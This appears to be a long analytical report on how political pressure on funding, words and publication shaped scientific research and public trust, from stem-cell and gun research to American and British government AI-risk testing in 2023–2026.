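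The result also depends on the comparison field. When the researchers compared embryonic stem-cell research with research on adult or animal stem cells, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because laboratories often worked with both kinds of cell. But if scientists had switched to other stem cells, American work on those should have grown and the gap should have widened. Either the policy also discouraged work on other stem cells, or American stem-cell science was losing ground for other reasons.

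### Gun research, where the evidence is weaker

The 1996 law against using CDC money to promote gun control is harder to study. In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, Stark and Shah (2017) used death rates to predict how much federal research money and how many medical papers each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States would attract. For gun violence, they predicted $1.4 billion in funding between 2004 and 2015, but it received $22 million (1.6%). They predicted 38,897 papers, but only 1,738 were published (4.5%). Sepsis killed about as many people and received more than 100 times as much money.

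These gaps are very large, but all the data come from after the law, so they cannot show that the law caused the gaps. Research on falls received even less money relative to deaths than research on guns did, although Congress had not restricted it in the same way. American funders neglect injury research in general, and the medical database probably missed many papers on guns by criminologists and economists.

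Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, did compare the years before and after the law. They counted papers on guns and young people alongside papers on other leading causes of death. According to Stark and Shah, gun papers increased between 1991 and 2010, but by less than expected. This is better evidence that the law mattered than the 1.6% figure, and it suggests a smaller effect. Ladapo and colleagues write that the law left CDC officials and researchers unsure what they could study, and similar uncertainty seems to have hurt stem-cell research.

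### Grants and flagged words in 2025

The Trump administration's cuts in 2025 were much larger. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion in early 2025. Early-career researchers were affected most. CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026) adds that the NIH froze another 1,534 grants between February and August. Ginexi (2026) said in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee that terminations and suspensions had reached at least 5,468 by April 2026, though courts had ordered some grants restored.

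The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026) reports that, in a lawsuit by University of California researchers, several agencies confirmed they had cut grants for projects whose viewpoints the administration disfavoured. The agencies relied heavily on keyword searches to identify these grants.

Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat*, tested whether researchers without grants also changed what they wrote, which a count of lost grants cannot show. They studied economics, where researchers post working papers soon after writing them and before journal review. In February 2025 the press published a list of words that federal agencies were flagging, including "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The researchers searched the abstracts of 28,081 economics papers from January 2020 to June 2026 for 197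 such terms. A language model judged each term in context, since "equity" can mean company shares and "race" can mean a contest. The researchers then compared American universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with those that get less.

From 2025, the share of papers that used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent American universities, relative to the less dependent ones. About 11% of papers in the sample used such a word, so the drop is roughly a quarter of the usual level. Relative to British papers, the share fell by 3 points at the more dependent universities and did not change at the less dependent ones.

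Only about 18% of the American papers acknowledged federal money, and the drop remained when Rohner and colleagues excluded those papers. They conclude that economists were probably censoring themselves. Another possible explanation is that university managers, with large medical and engineering grants to protect, were discouraging certain topics. The drop was no larger at universities that had publicly closed diversity offices or rewritten their websites, but the researchers could not see private advice to staff. Senior economists cut back as much as junior ones, so job security does not seem to have offered much protection.

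The result is fragile. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap this large up to about 5% of the time, depending on the method. When the researchers classified economists by their own university instead of by where most of the team worked, the drop shrank to 1.2 points and could easily have been due to chance. A slight rise in such papers at the less dependent universities may also explain part of the gap.

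A decline in flagged words does not always mean a decline in research. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists avoided whole subjects. But in environmental research, the flagged words became rarer while the number of papers hardly changed. The list covered only a quarter of environmental papers, so authors could easily keep the subject and change the wording. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines a similar change in medicine, where the NIH's reviews of its awards in 2025 changed what the government counts as minority health research, even where the funding continued.

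### Losing colleagues and losing contact

Political restrictions can also remove researchers, as when the Nazi government dismissed several leading scientists from some German departments and none from others. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used this difference as a natural experiment in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Professors who stayed in depleted departments were about as productive as before unless they had lost good co-authors. Doctoral students in these departments did worse because they had few contacts outside their own university.

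A second study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012), compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientific talent reduced its output by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much departments normally differ. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The effect of losing people also lasted much longer. Both studies compare German departments with one another, so they leave out any harm that Nazi rule did to all of them. They also don't measure what the émigrés achieved abroad, which made the loss to world science smaller than the loss to Germany.

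The First World War cut scientists off from one another but left them in their posts. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used the Harvard library's entry stamps to measure how long German journals took to arrive. One chemistry journal took about 26 days before the war and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, scientists in the Allied countries organized a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues that lasted until 1926. Citations to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's prewar work did not fall in the same way, so the most likely explanation is that scientists had not seen the new research, rather than that they refused to cite it.

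Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the enemy side with scientists who had relied on their own country's. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work much more than American biologists had, and after 1914 their output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much among scientists who had depended on the best 1% of foreign papers as among those who had depended on the best 3%, and it fell most among the most productive researchers. Because a world war disrupts science in many other ways, the researchers compared people within the same camp and broad field and left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. They also checked 6,500 obituaries and found that the affected scientists had not died in greater numbers. The result held up, but it concerns isolation, not censorship.

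### What the counts leave out

All these studies count things such as papers, citations, words or grants, but do not measure whether the surviving research is true. A count of Soviet papers on heredity in 1950, for example, would have included everything that Lysenko's followers published.

Suppose scientists would publish 100 studies of some danger without any restriction, and half would find it serious. If a restriction removes a quarter of the studies at random, about 37 or 38 remain on each side, and readers still see an evenly divided field. If it removes half of the worrying studies and none of the reassuring ones, 25 worrying and 50 reassuring studies remain. Both restrictions leave 75 studies, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting, although only the selective one misleads readers. To detect this bias, researchers would have to compare the studies' findings before and after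 the restriction, or with and without government funding.

The risk of bias depends on what a government objects to. Bush objected to the destruction of embryos, and there is little reason to think that his policy biased the results of stem-cell experiments. Congress acted on gun research after researchers had linked gun ownership to harm, so its law discouraged them from reaching that conclusion as well as from studying the topic. The surviving studies could therefore underestimate the harm, but they could also overestimate it if only the most committed researchers stayed in the field.

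Iaria and colleagues come closest to measuring the quality of research. They counted research that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and they searched 2.5 million American patents for new words that scientists had coined, such as "magnetron", a device that generates microwaves. Inventors seldom build on ideas that do not work, so the patents are a partial check on whether the research was correct. Scientists cut off from the best foreign work did worse on both measures.

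### Which findings apply to AI

The stem-cell study is somewhat reassuring because private money eventually made up most of the shortfall in government funding, and AI has far more private money. But recovery took about six years, which is a long time to wait for evidence about AI. Stem-cell donors also mostly wanted cures and had no reason to prefer one experimental result to another, whereas AI companies have a stake in what research on AI risk finds. If a government stopped funding research on catastrophic risk, the work would depend on charities and those companies. If it stopped funding sceptical research instead, the companies would have an obvious reason to pay for it. Famous universities would probably cope better than others in either case.

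The flagged-words study is probably the closest parallel. It suggests that pressure can affect people who receive no government money, as long as their employer does. An AI company that sells to the government or needs its permission could pass pressure on to its staff in the same way. The size of the effect there is uncertain, because the study covers academics, who mostly choose what to post. Companies decide what their researchers publish and hold back a good deal for commercial reasons, so a drop in their papers on AI risk would be hard to trace to the government.

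The findings on students and isolation should also apply in part. Companies recruit from university laboratories, so cuts that push out doctoral students would affect them a few years later. Papers now cross borders in seconds, so a boycott could not delay them as the war delayed German journals, but secrecy still can. If the most important results on AI risk come from a small number of companies and government testers, withholding a few reports could do disproportionate harm, much as losing access to the best 1% of foreign papers did after 1914. The gun study's main estimate is the least useful here because it cannot separate the law's effect from that of long-standing neglect.

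Researchers could repeat the flagged-words design on AI papers by comparing universities that depend more and less on federal money before and after January 2025. They would have to classify papers by topic rather than vocabulary, because an author can replace "safety" with "security" without changing the work. Britain would be a poor comparison group because its government renamed its own AI institute in February 2025, within weeks of the policy change in Washington.

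## Surveys of government scientists and experiments on public trust

Only researchers know what they held back from publication, so counts of papers and words can't measure it. Surveys can help, though every percentage depends partly on who replied.

### Scientists who changed their work

In July 2003, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. That October, a congressional aide mistakenly sent the NIH a conservative Christian lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant on the list and withdrew no money.

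Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers two to three years later and then sent a questionnaire to all 162, of whom 82 (51%) replied. Half of those who replied said they now kept "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" out of the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Seventeen percent had dropped a study or chosen not to renew it, and 7% had reshaped one to make it politically safer. Four people changed jobs or careers, and one of them left academic research.

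In the group, 55% thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% expected more trouble getting funding themselves. Kempner attributes this difference to their trust in the disguised wording they used. That wording also meant she could no longer use a keyword search to check whether the NIH was funding less of this research.

Congress had not adopted an official position on sex research, so hostile attention alone seems to have been enough to make some of these scientists remove words. Kempner had no comparison group, though, and relied on people's memories, so she does not claim to have shown that the controversy caused the changes. The missing replies could bias the result in either direction, since three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena for the data, while eight were eager to talk. The true share who removed words would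 be 26% if none of the people who failed to reply had done so, and 75% if all of them had. Even 26% is high, given that nobody lost a grant.

Some self-censorship would have happened without government pressure, because academics also fear their peers. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 review, cites a national survey of American faculty in which 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. A quarter of the faculty surveyed said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications.

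Funders try to suppress findings too. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted 208 researchers who had published trials on subjects such as diet, smoking and sexual health. Half replied, and 18% of those reported at least one attempt by a funder to suppress the findings. The true rate is probably higher, because the survey covered only published trials and so missed any that funders had kept from publication.

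### American federal scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2018), an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in science, has surveyed American federal scientists since the mid-2000s. In early 2018, during Trump's first term, it sent an anonymous survey to more than 63,000 people at 16 agencies, and roughly 7% responded. On average, half of the respondents agreed that political interests hindered science-based decisions at their agency, according to SEJ's *Federal Agencies*, and some reported requests to remove "climate change" from their work.

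The group repeated its survey at six agencies in autumn 2022, under Biden. *Getting Science Back on Track* (Desikan and Carter, 2023) reported better morale and less interference, and *Ask a Scientist* (Negin, 2023) called the working environment the most supportive since the surveys began. PEER, a group that supports public employees who report wrongdoing, pointed out that only 1,828 of the 46,616 scientists invited, less than 4%, had replied. The results therefore describe only the scientists who chose to reply. Scientists who disliked Trump may also have judged their agencies more harshly while he was president.

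Larson, Goldman and colleagues found in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* that reports of interference in 2018 were higher than in earlier surveys at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Fish and Wildlife Service, but not at the CDC or the Food and Drug Administration. Dislike of Trump cannot easily explain this pattern, because it should have raised the figures at all four agencies.

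Larson and colleagues conclude that an agency's leaders and clear *scientific-integrity rules* both matter. Such rules typically forbid officials to alter findings for political reasons and protect staff who object. The EPA adopted such a policy in 2012, but reports of interference still rose when its leadership changed, which fits poorly with the conclusion about rules. Staff also have to believe that the rules will protect them. The government in office during the 2022 survey had made a point of strengthening the rules. Even so, only 45% of respondents agreed that they knew how to report harassment from outside their agency and would get enough protection, and 28% disagreed, according to *Top Three Findings from the Latest UCS Survey of Federal Scientists*.

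In March 2025, as the NIH was ending grants, the journal *Nature* polled its readers, and three quarters of the roughly 1,600 scientists in the United States who responded said they were considering a move abroad. Respondents chose whether to take part, and many who consider moving may never move. Rohner and colleagues' study of flagged words is better evidence for that year because it did not depend on people's willingness to admit their own behavior.

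### Canada before and after

Under Prime Minister Stephen Harper, many Canadian government scientists needed approval before they could speak to journalists. In June 2013 their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, hired a polling firm to survey its members, and published the results as *The Big Chill*. Of the 15,398 scientists invited, 4,069 (26%) replied, and 90% of those did not feel they could speak freely to the media about their work.

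Justin Trudeau's government took office in November 2015 and told its science minister to let scientists speak. The scientists' union, PIPSC, then got a right to speak written into its members' contracts. It repeated its survey in 2017, and about 3,000 scientists replied. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* reports that the share who said they could not speak freely had fallen to 53%.

The union had a grievance against Harper, and his angriest critics may have been the keenest to reply. That could explain part of the fall but hardly all of it, so the improvement was probably real. If the true share had been 53% in both years, scientists who felt gagged would have had to be eight times as likely as their colleagues to answer in 2013, and no more likely in 2017.

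The cause of the change is harder to establish. The government, the speech rules and the contracts all changed within about two years, and nobody surveyed a comparable group whose rules stayed the same. Canada's formal scientific-integrity policy came in 2018, after the second survey, so the two surveys cannot test its effect. They do suggest that scientists regain some candour fairly quickly once they are allowed to speak, but that a good deal of caution remains. Scientists silenced by one government may expect the next to do the same. Some of the 53% may also have been describing ordinary employment, since few people in any job can say whatever they like to a reporter. Without a figure for scientists outside government, it is unclear how low the share could go.

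### Silence and lip service

None of these surveys measures the conformity rate, which the earlier arithmetic assumed to be one half. They mostly measure whether scientists stay silent or disguise their work, and dropping a study is not the same as saying publicly that the official answer is correct.

Silence weakens the evidence from experts less than lip service does. In the earlier example, an honest expert's "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. If 17% of the experts who would say "dangerous" kept quiet instead, the ratio for "safe" among those who still spoke would rise only to 0.28. If 17% of all experts said "safe" whatever they believed, it would rise to 0.40. The 17% is the share of Kempner's respondents who dropped a study. They were one group of health researchers, so the figure would be a guess for people who work on AI. A survey could not easily improve on that guess at a unit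 as small as CAISSI, where a few details about a respondent would identify them.

### When a scientific body takes a side

The public also hears official positions and has to decide whom to believe. The best experiment on this studied a scientific endorsement of a politician. That is the reverse of a government endorsing a scientific claim, but both link scientists with one party.

In October 2020, *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment conducted the following summer with 4,260 Americans recruited online. Half, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading the summary lowered trust that *Nature* gives informed advice by 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the existing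 gap between them and Biden supporters. Among Biden supporters, it raised trust by only 0.11 standard deviations.

Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, from *Nature* or from other sources. About 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the *Nature* article, against 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by much less (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations). Reading about the endorsement changed hardly anyone's mind about Biden or Trump.

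Trust scores measure how far people rely on a source, not how far they should. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were certain that *Nature* had made one, which suggests that they were learning something about the journal and not just annoyed by a reminder of politics. It is reasonable to discount an adviser who turns out to have a preference, as Morris's minister does. A fall in trust would be good if many experts are only repeating an official answer, but it is harmful when the source was accurate, as *Nature* presumably was about vaccines.

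Despite the loss of trust, Zhang found no clear change in whether people believed in human-caused climate change, even after reminding them of the endorsement. An earlier experiment, which Zhang cites, found that climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. A government testing body could probably publish an alarming result, and even recommend a rule, without losing the trust of half its audience, as long as it did not seem to be campaigning for a party. Nobody knows how long any of these effects lasted.

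### When a party leader speaks

In spring 2021 many Trump voters were refusing COVID-19 vaccines. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Some watched a video of Trump recommending the vaccine, and others watched an expert giving facts about it. Compared with a control group, those who saw Trump were 85% more likely to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get fully vaccinated. The expert video made no detectable difference. Because the sample was small, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect of the Trump video could be anything from almost nothing to more than a tripling.

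Sophia Pink and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger experiment that year. Among 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans, those who saw an endorsement from Republican leaders had intentions to get vaccinated about 6% higher than those who saw a neutral message, and 7% higher than those who saw an endorsement from Democratic leaders. So leaders can modestly shift their followers on a scientific question, but the same endorsement from the other party's leaders does not help.

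These experiments suggest that a president who dismisses AI risk would lower his own voters' concern, and that a president who warns about it would raise concern mainly in his own party. Few voters can judge the technical arguments themselves, which should make them rely more on leaders. But the vaccine videos showed Trump recommending something that surprised his audience, and a familiar message may have less effect.

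### Did the president move opinion on AI?

Until recently, Republicans and Democrats differed little in their concern about AI. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (Progressive Review, 2026) cites Pew Research Center figures from June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in earlier years. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 people and found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

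Trump called AI risk a hoax in mid-September 2026. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a YouGov survey conducted from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. This doesn't show that concern among Republicans fell from 84% to 29%, because the Wisconsin figure includes everyone who chose "somewhat", "mostly" or "very" risky, while YouGov's counts only the strongest answer.

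Comparing one pollster's figures over time is safer. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

This has two possible explanations. Alarming news may have raised concern generally, while Trump's enthusiasm for AI kept conservatives from becoming more worried. Or conservatives may have held steady for their own reasons while liberals turned against a technology they had come to associate with him. Independents were closer to Democrats than to Republicans in the September poll, which slightly favours the first explanation. Either way, much of the divergence probably came before the hoax posts. In May, Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans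 had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, and suggested that Trump's support for the technology might be reassuring his party.

The public as a whole remained concerned about AI. After the posts, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

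Many Republicans had not adopted Trump's view either. The online poll *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, perhaps too early to show the full effect of the posts. Among Republicans, 77% approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Asked what mattered most in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% innovation. They were also hearing other views from their own party, as more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

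Trump had sent the opposite signal himself that spring, when officials said he was considering a plan to test advanced models before release. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 77% of 750 Republican voters supported the plan. The question named Trump, so the result doesn't separate support for the tests from support for him. The pollsters could have separated the two by leaving his name off half the questionnaires.

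Polls could easily have missed a small effect of the September posts. If two polls each reach 500 Republicans, chance alone can produce a difference of about six points, which is as large as the effects in the better vaccine experiment. Interviewing the same people again would detect smaller changes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned a standing panel of adults about AI in early 2026 and again in June and July, so another round would allow a before-and-after comparison. Even that could not separate the effect of Trump's posts from the effects of the warnings and AI incidents that prompted them.

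Poll answers about AI risk may also not reflect firm beliefs. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Someone who really expected extinction would presumably rank AI higher. Some of these voters may be repeating a view they have heard, and some partisans may be answering to show support for their side. If so, a president could change what his supporters tell pollsters about AI without changing what they would accept from him.

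## American and British government science on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

A president's opinion on AI seems to shift his own voters only a little, but he has much more power over the scientists his government employs. Since 2023, two American presidents have used that power to change what federal AI researchers study, write and publish. The table sorts the main steps into policy choices (what to regulate, fund or organize), rulings on fact (whether the danger is real) and rules about speech (what people may write or publish).

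| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs an order on AI safety | Policy choice, with a limited ruling on fact |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes it | Policy choice |
| March 2025 | A research agreement drops "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | Rule about speech, for research partners |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Policy choice |
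| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI security | Policy choice, with secret testing |
| June 2026 | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing evaluations | Rule about speech |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump calls an AI takeover a "HOAX" | Statement about fact, with no power behind it |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" | Rule about speech |
| Autumn 2026 | Trump commissions a report on AI risks from his science advisers | Question of fact, not yet answered |
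| October–November 2026 | Officials at the testing unit, now CAISSI, start answering to the White House | Policy choice |

Only Trump's post of 14 September denies the catastrophic-risk claim, and he set no penalty for disagreeing with him. The steps that restrict researchers leave open whether the claim is true.

### From "safety" to "security"

Biden endorsed part of the catastrophic-risk claim in his executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report their safety tests to the government. It defined these models partly by the serious risks they could pose, such as helping amateurs make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception. It did not mention extinction or estimate how likely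 any of these outcomes were. Sceptics faced no penalty for disagreeing, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, continued to dismiss the idea of an AI takeover. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in a document that cancelled dozens of Biden's policies. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for AI free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He took no position in it on whether AI could escape human control.

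In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported that the institute's staff had not been on the guest list and that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of recent hires. The institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were recent hires, so it was unclear whether officials objected to its work on AI safety or were firing whoever was easiest to fire.

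In early March NIST sent a new research agreement to the institute's partners, a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that NIST instructed them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In the previous version, NIST had strongly encouraged them to look for models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. The rule covered only work done with the institute, so partners could still publish on AI safety independently. But those who wanted to stay in the consortium now knew which words to avoid, much as grant applicants did from that year's lists of flagged words. Biometric Update quotes LeCun calling the administration's approach a "witch hunt in academia". His objection deserves some weight because he does not share the fears usually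 associated with "AI safety".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, saying that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The idea of dropping "safety" from the name also had support in Congress. Axios reported that lawmakers from both parties had earlier backed a bill to rename the institute, and Republican congressman Jay Obernolte wanted to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

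Lutnick's department told the renamed unit to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Misuse is much easier to demonstrate than loss of control, so the instructions favoured research on misuse, without denying either danger. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, but it also told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to AI risks. In 2025 the administration mostly cut official work on the harms AI does now and kept much of the work on catastrophic risks, which it described as security.

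The Congressional Research Service describes a similar shift from safety, meaning giving AI human values, to security, meaning protecting AI systems from attack.

### Secret tests and the end of public reports

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested licensing AI models the way regulators approve new medicines, but the policy that followed was less strict. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from a Washington policy institute, says Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May after technology executives and some of his own advisers objected. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a powerful model before its release to selected partners. Executive Order 14409, which he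 signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days, and companies can decline to take part.

Trump told the National Security Agency and other departments to build what the White House text calls "a classified benchmarking process" and to use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The tests measure only a model's ability to hack. A model that was very good at helping someone make a pathogen, or at deceiving its supervisors, would not qualify on those grounds. CSIS criticized Trump for giving his chief of staff a role in designating these models, which it took as a sign that political judgement would count for more than technical expertise.

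A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect. The instruction stemmed from growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account.

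National security is a good reason to withhold some of this work, because a report explaining how a model broke into a particular system could help an attacker do the same. But it is a weak reason to withhold everything. Testers can say that a model solved 8 of 10 hacking exercises without publishing the solutions, and companies already announce such results about their own products. These summaries would also help hospitals and banks judge how urgently they need to fix their software.

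Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within three weeks of the report. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted that the National Security Agency should have a leading role, but argued that public findings help every researcher who comes later and that CAISI had used them to warn American businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models. He cited two evaluations of models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, dated September 2025 and May 2026.

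Those examples count against the idea that officials silenced the unit because they disliked its conclusions, since reports of flaws in Chinese models suited the administration. They also point to a risk of selective publication if reports resume. Suppose CAISI tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds serious problems in half of each group, and publishes only the Chinese results. Every report would be accurate, but readers would conclude that only Chinese models have serious problems.

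Before the halt, officials published the reports by custom, and nobody had a right to them. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or cover every leading company. It gives 1 August as the deadline for the new testing system. If officials had meant only to pause publication, it should have resumed around then, but it had not by 8 November, when ABC News reported on the unit. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was also refusing to release information about the framework that replaced the old arrangements.

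### The "hoax" posts

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Two days later Trump said on social media that an AI takeover, the end of humanity "and all other things bad" were a hoax. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also said that day that slowing down would please only China and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. He asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

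A slowdown might well help China, but that is an argument about policy and doesn't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Trump's question about the executives is, if anything, a reason to take them more seriously. A company that asks for rules likely to ruin it is not obviously serving itself, and such advice carries the most weight in Morris's model.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has a better version of the argument. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that Sacks blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated campaign linked to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Strict rules could hurt small rivals more than they hurt Anthropic or OpenAI. If executives would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real,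 the warnings are not evidence either way, so a listener should ignore them rather than conclude that AI is safe. The argument also does not apply to worried researchers who have no company to protect.

Trump's government took seriously some of the risks he called a hoax. His June order mentioned new national security considerations, and his officials had stopped CAISI's reports because they feared misuse. In the posts calling them a hoax, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. These positions are consistent only if he meant that AI will not take over by itself, but his words went further than that. A federal scientist who wanted to please him would have had trouble working out which finding to produce, much as Soviet philosophers had to guess what Stalin disliked about a textbook. That uncertainty probably protects honest testers a little, but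 it could also lead cautious ones to avoid the subject.

The Truthdig opinion piece *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that by treating American leadership in technology as a matter of national security, the administration can present any slowdown as a strategic danger. On this view, officials still spoke of vast stakes but had changed the threat from AI itself to losing the race for it. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* supports that reading. It opens with the statement that America is in a race for super intelligence, followed by "We intend to win it."

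### "Super Intelligence"

Trump told the United Nations in September that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. On 29 September he signed an order telling US agencies to use that name, in which he cited no other consultation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The White House justified the change in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) by saying that the old name implies tools that only copy human thinking.

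In the order published by the White House, Trump declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old term wherever the rule applies. He exempted existing regulations, contracts, grants and archives, and named no penalty. He gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition to Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in current law.

Some agencies adopted the new term quickly. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by the day after the order, though it still linked to an "AI Risk Management Framework". In *Super Intelligence*, the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, calls itself a major funder of "SI research". The official website has relabelled a 2025 order on exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack".

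So far the rule has done more to spread the president's term, "super intelligence", than to silence anyone. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute that the order does not bind, renamed its AI programme in November. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond writes that "artificial intelligence" covers everything down to spam filters, whereas super intelligence means persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts. He calls the prospect of such systems automating their own research an urgent question of national readiness. Hammond adopted the president's term to draw attention to the technology that worries people most. But Trump's order gives the term the legal meaning of AI, which includes spam filters, so Hammond and a federal official could now use it to mean very different things.

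This will probably confuse the record. Anyone who tried to count federal research on superintelligence by searching for the word would now find projects on crop forecasting and medical scans. Kempner had the same trouble when sex researchers disguised their grant titles, though in this case the government did the disguising.

### Who supervises the testers

In April 2026 Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the testing unit, so Cairncross had been one of its managers for about two months when he helped stop its reports. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

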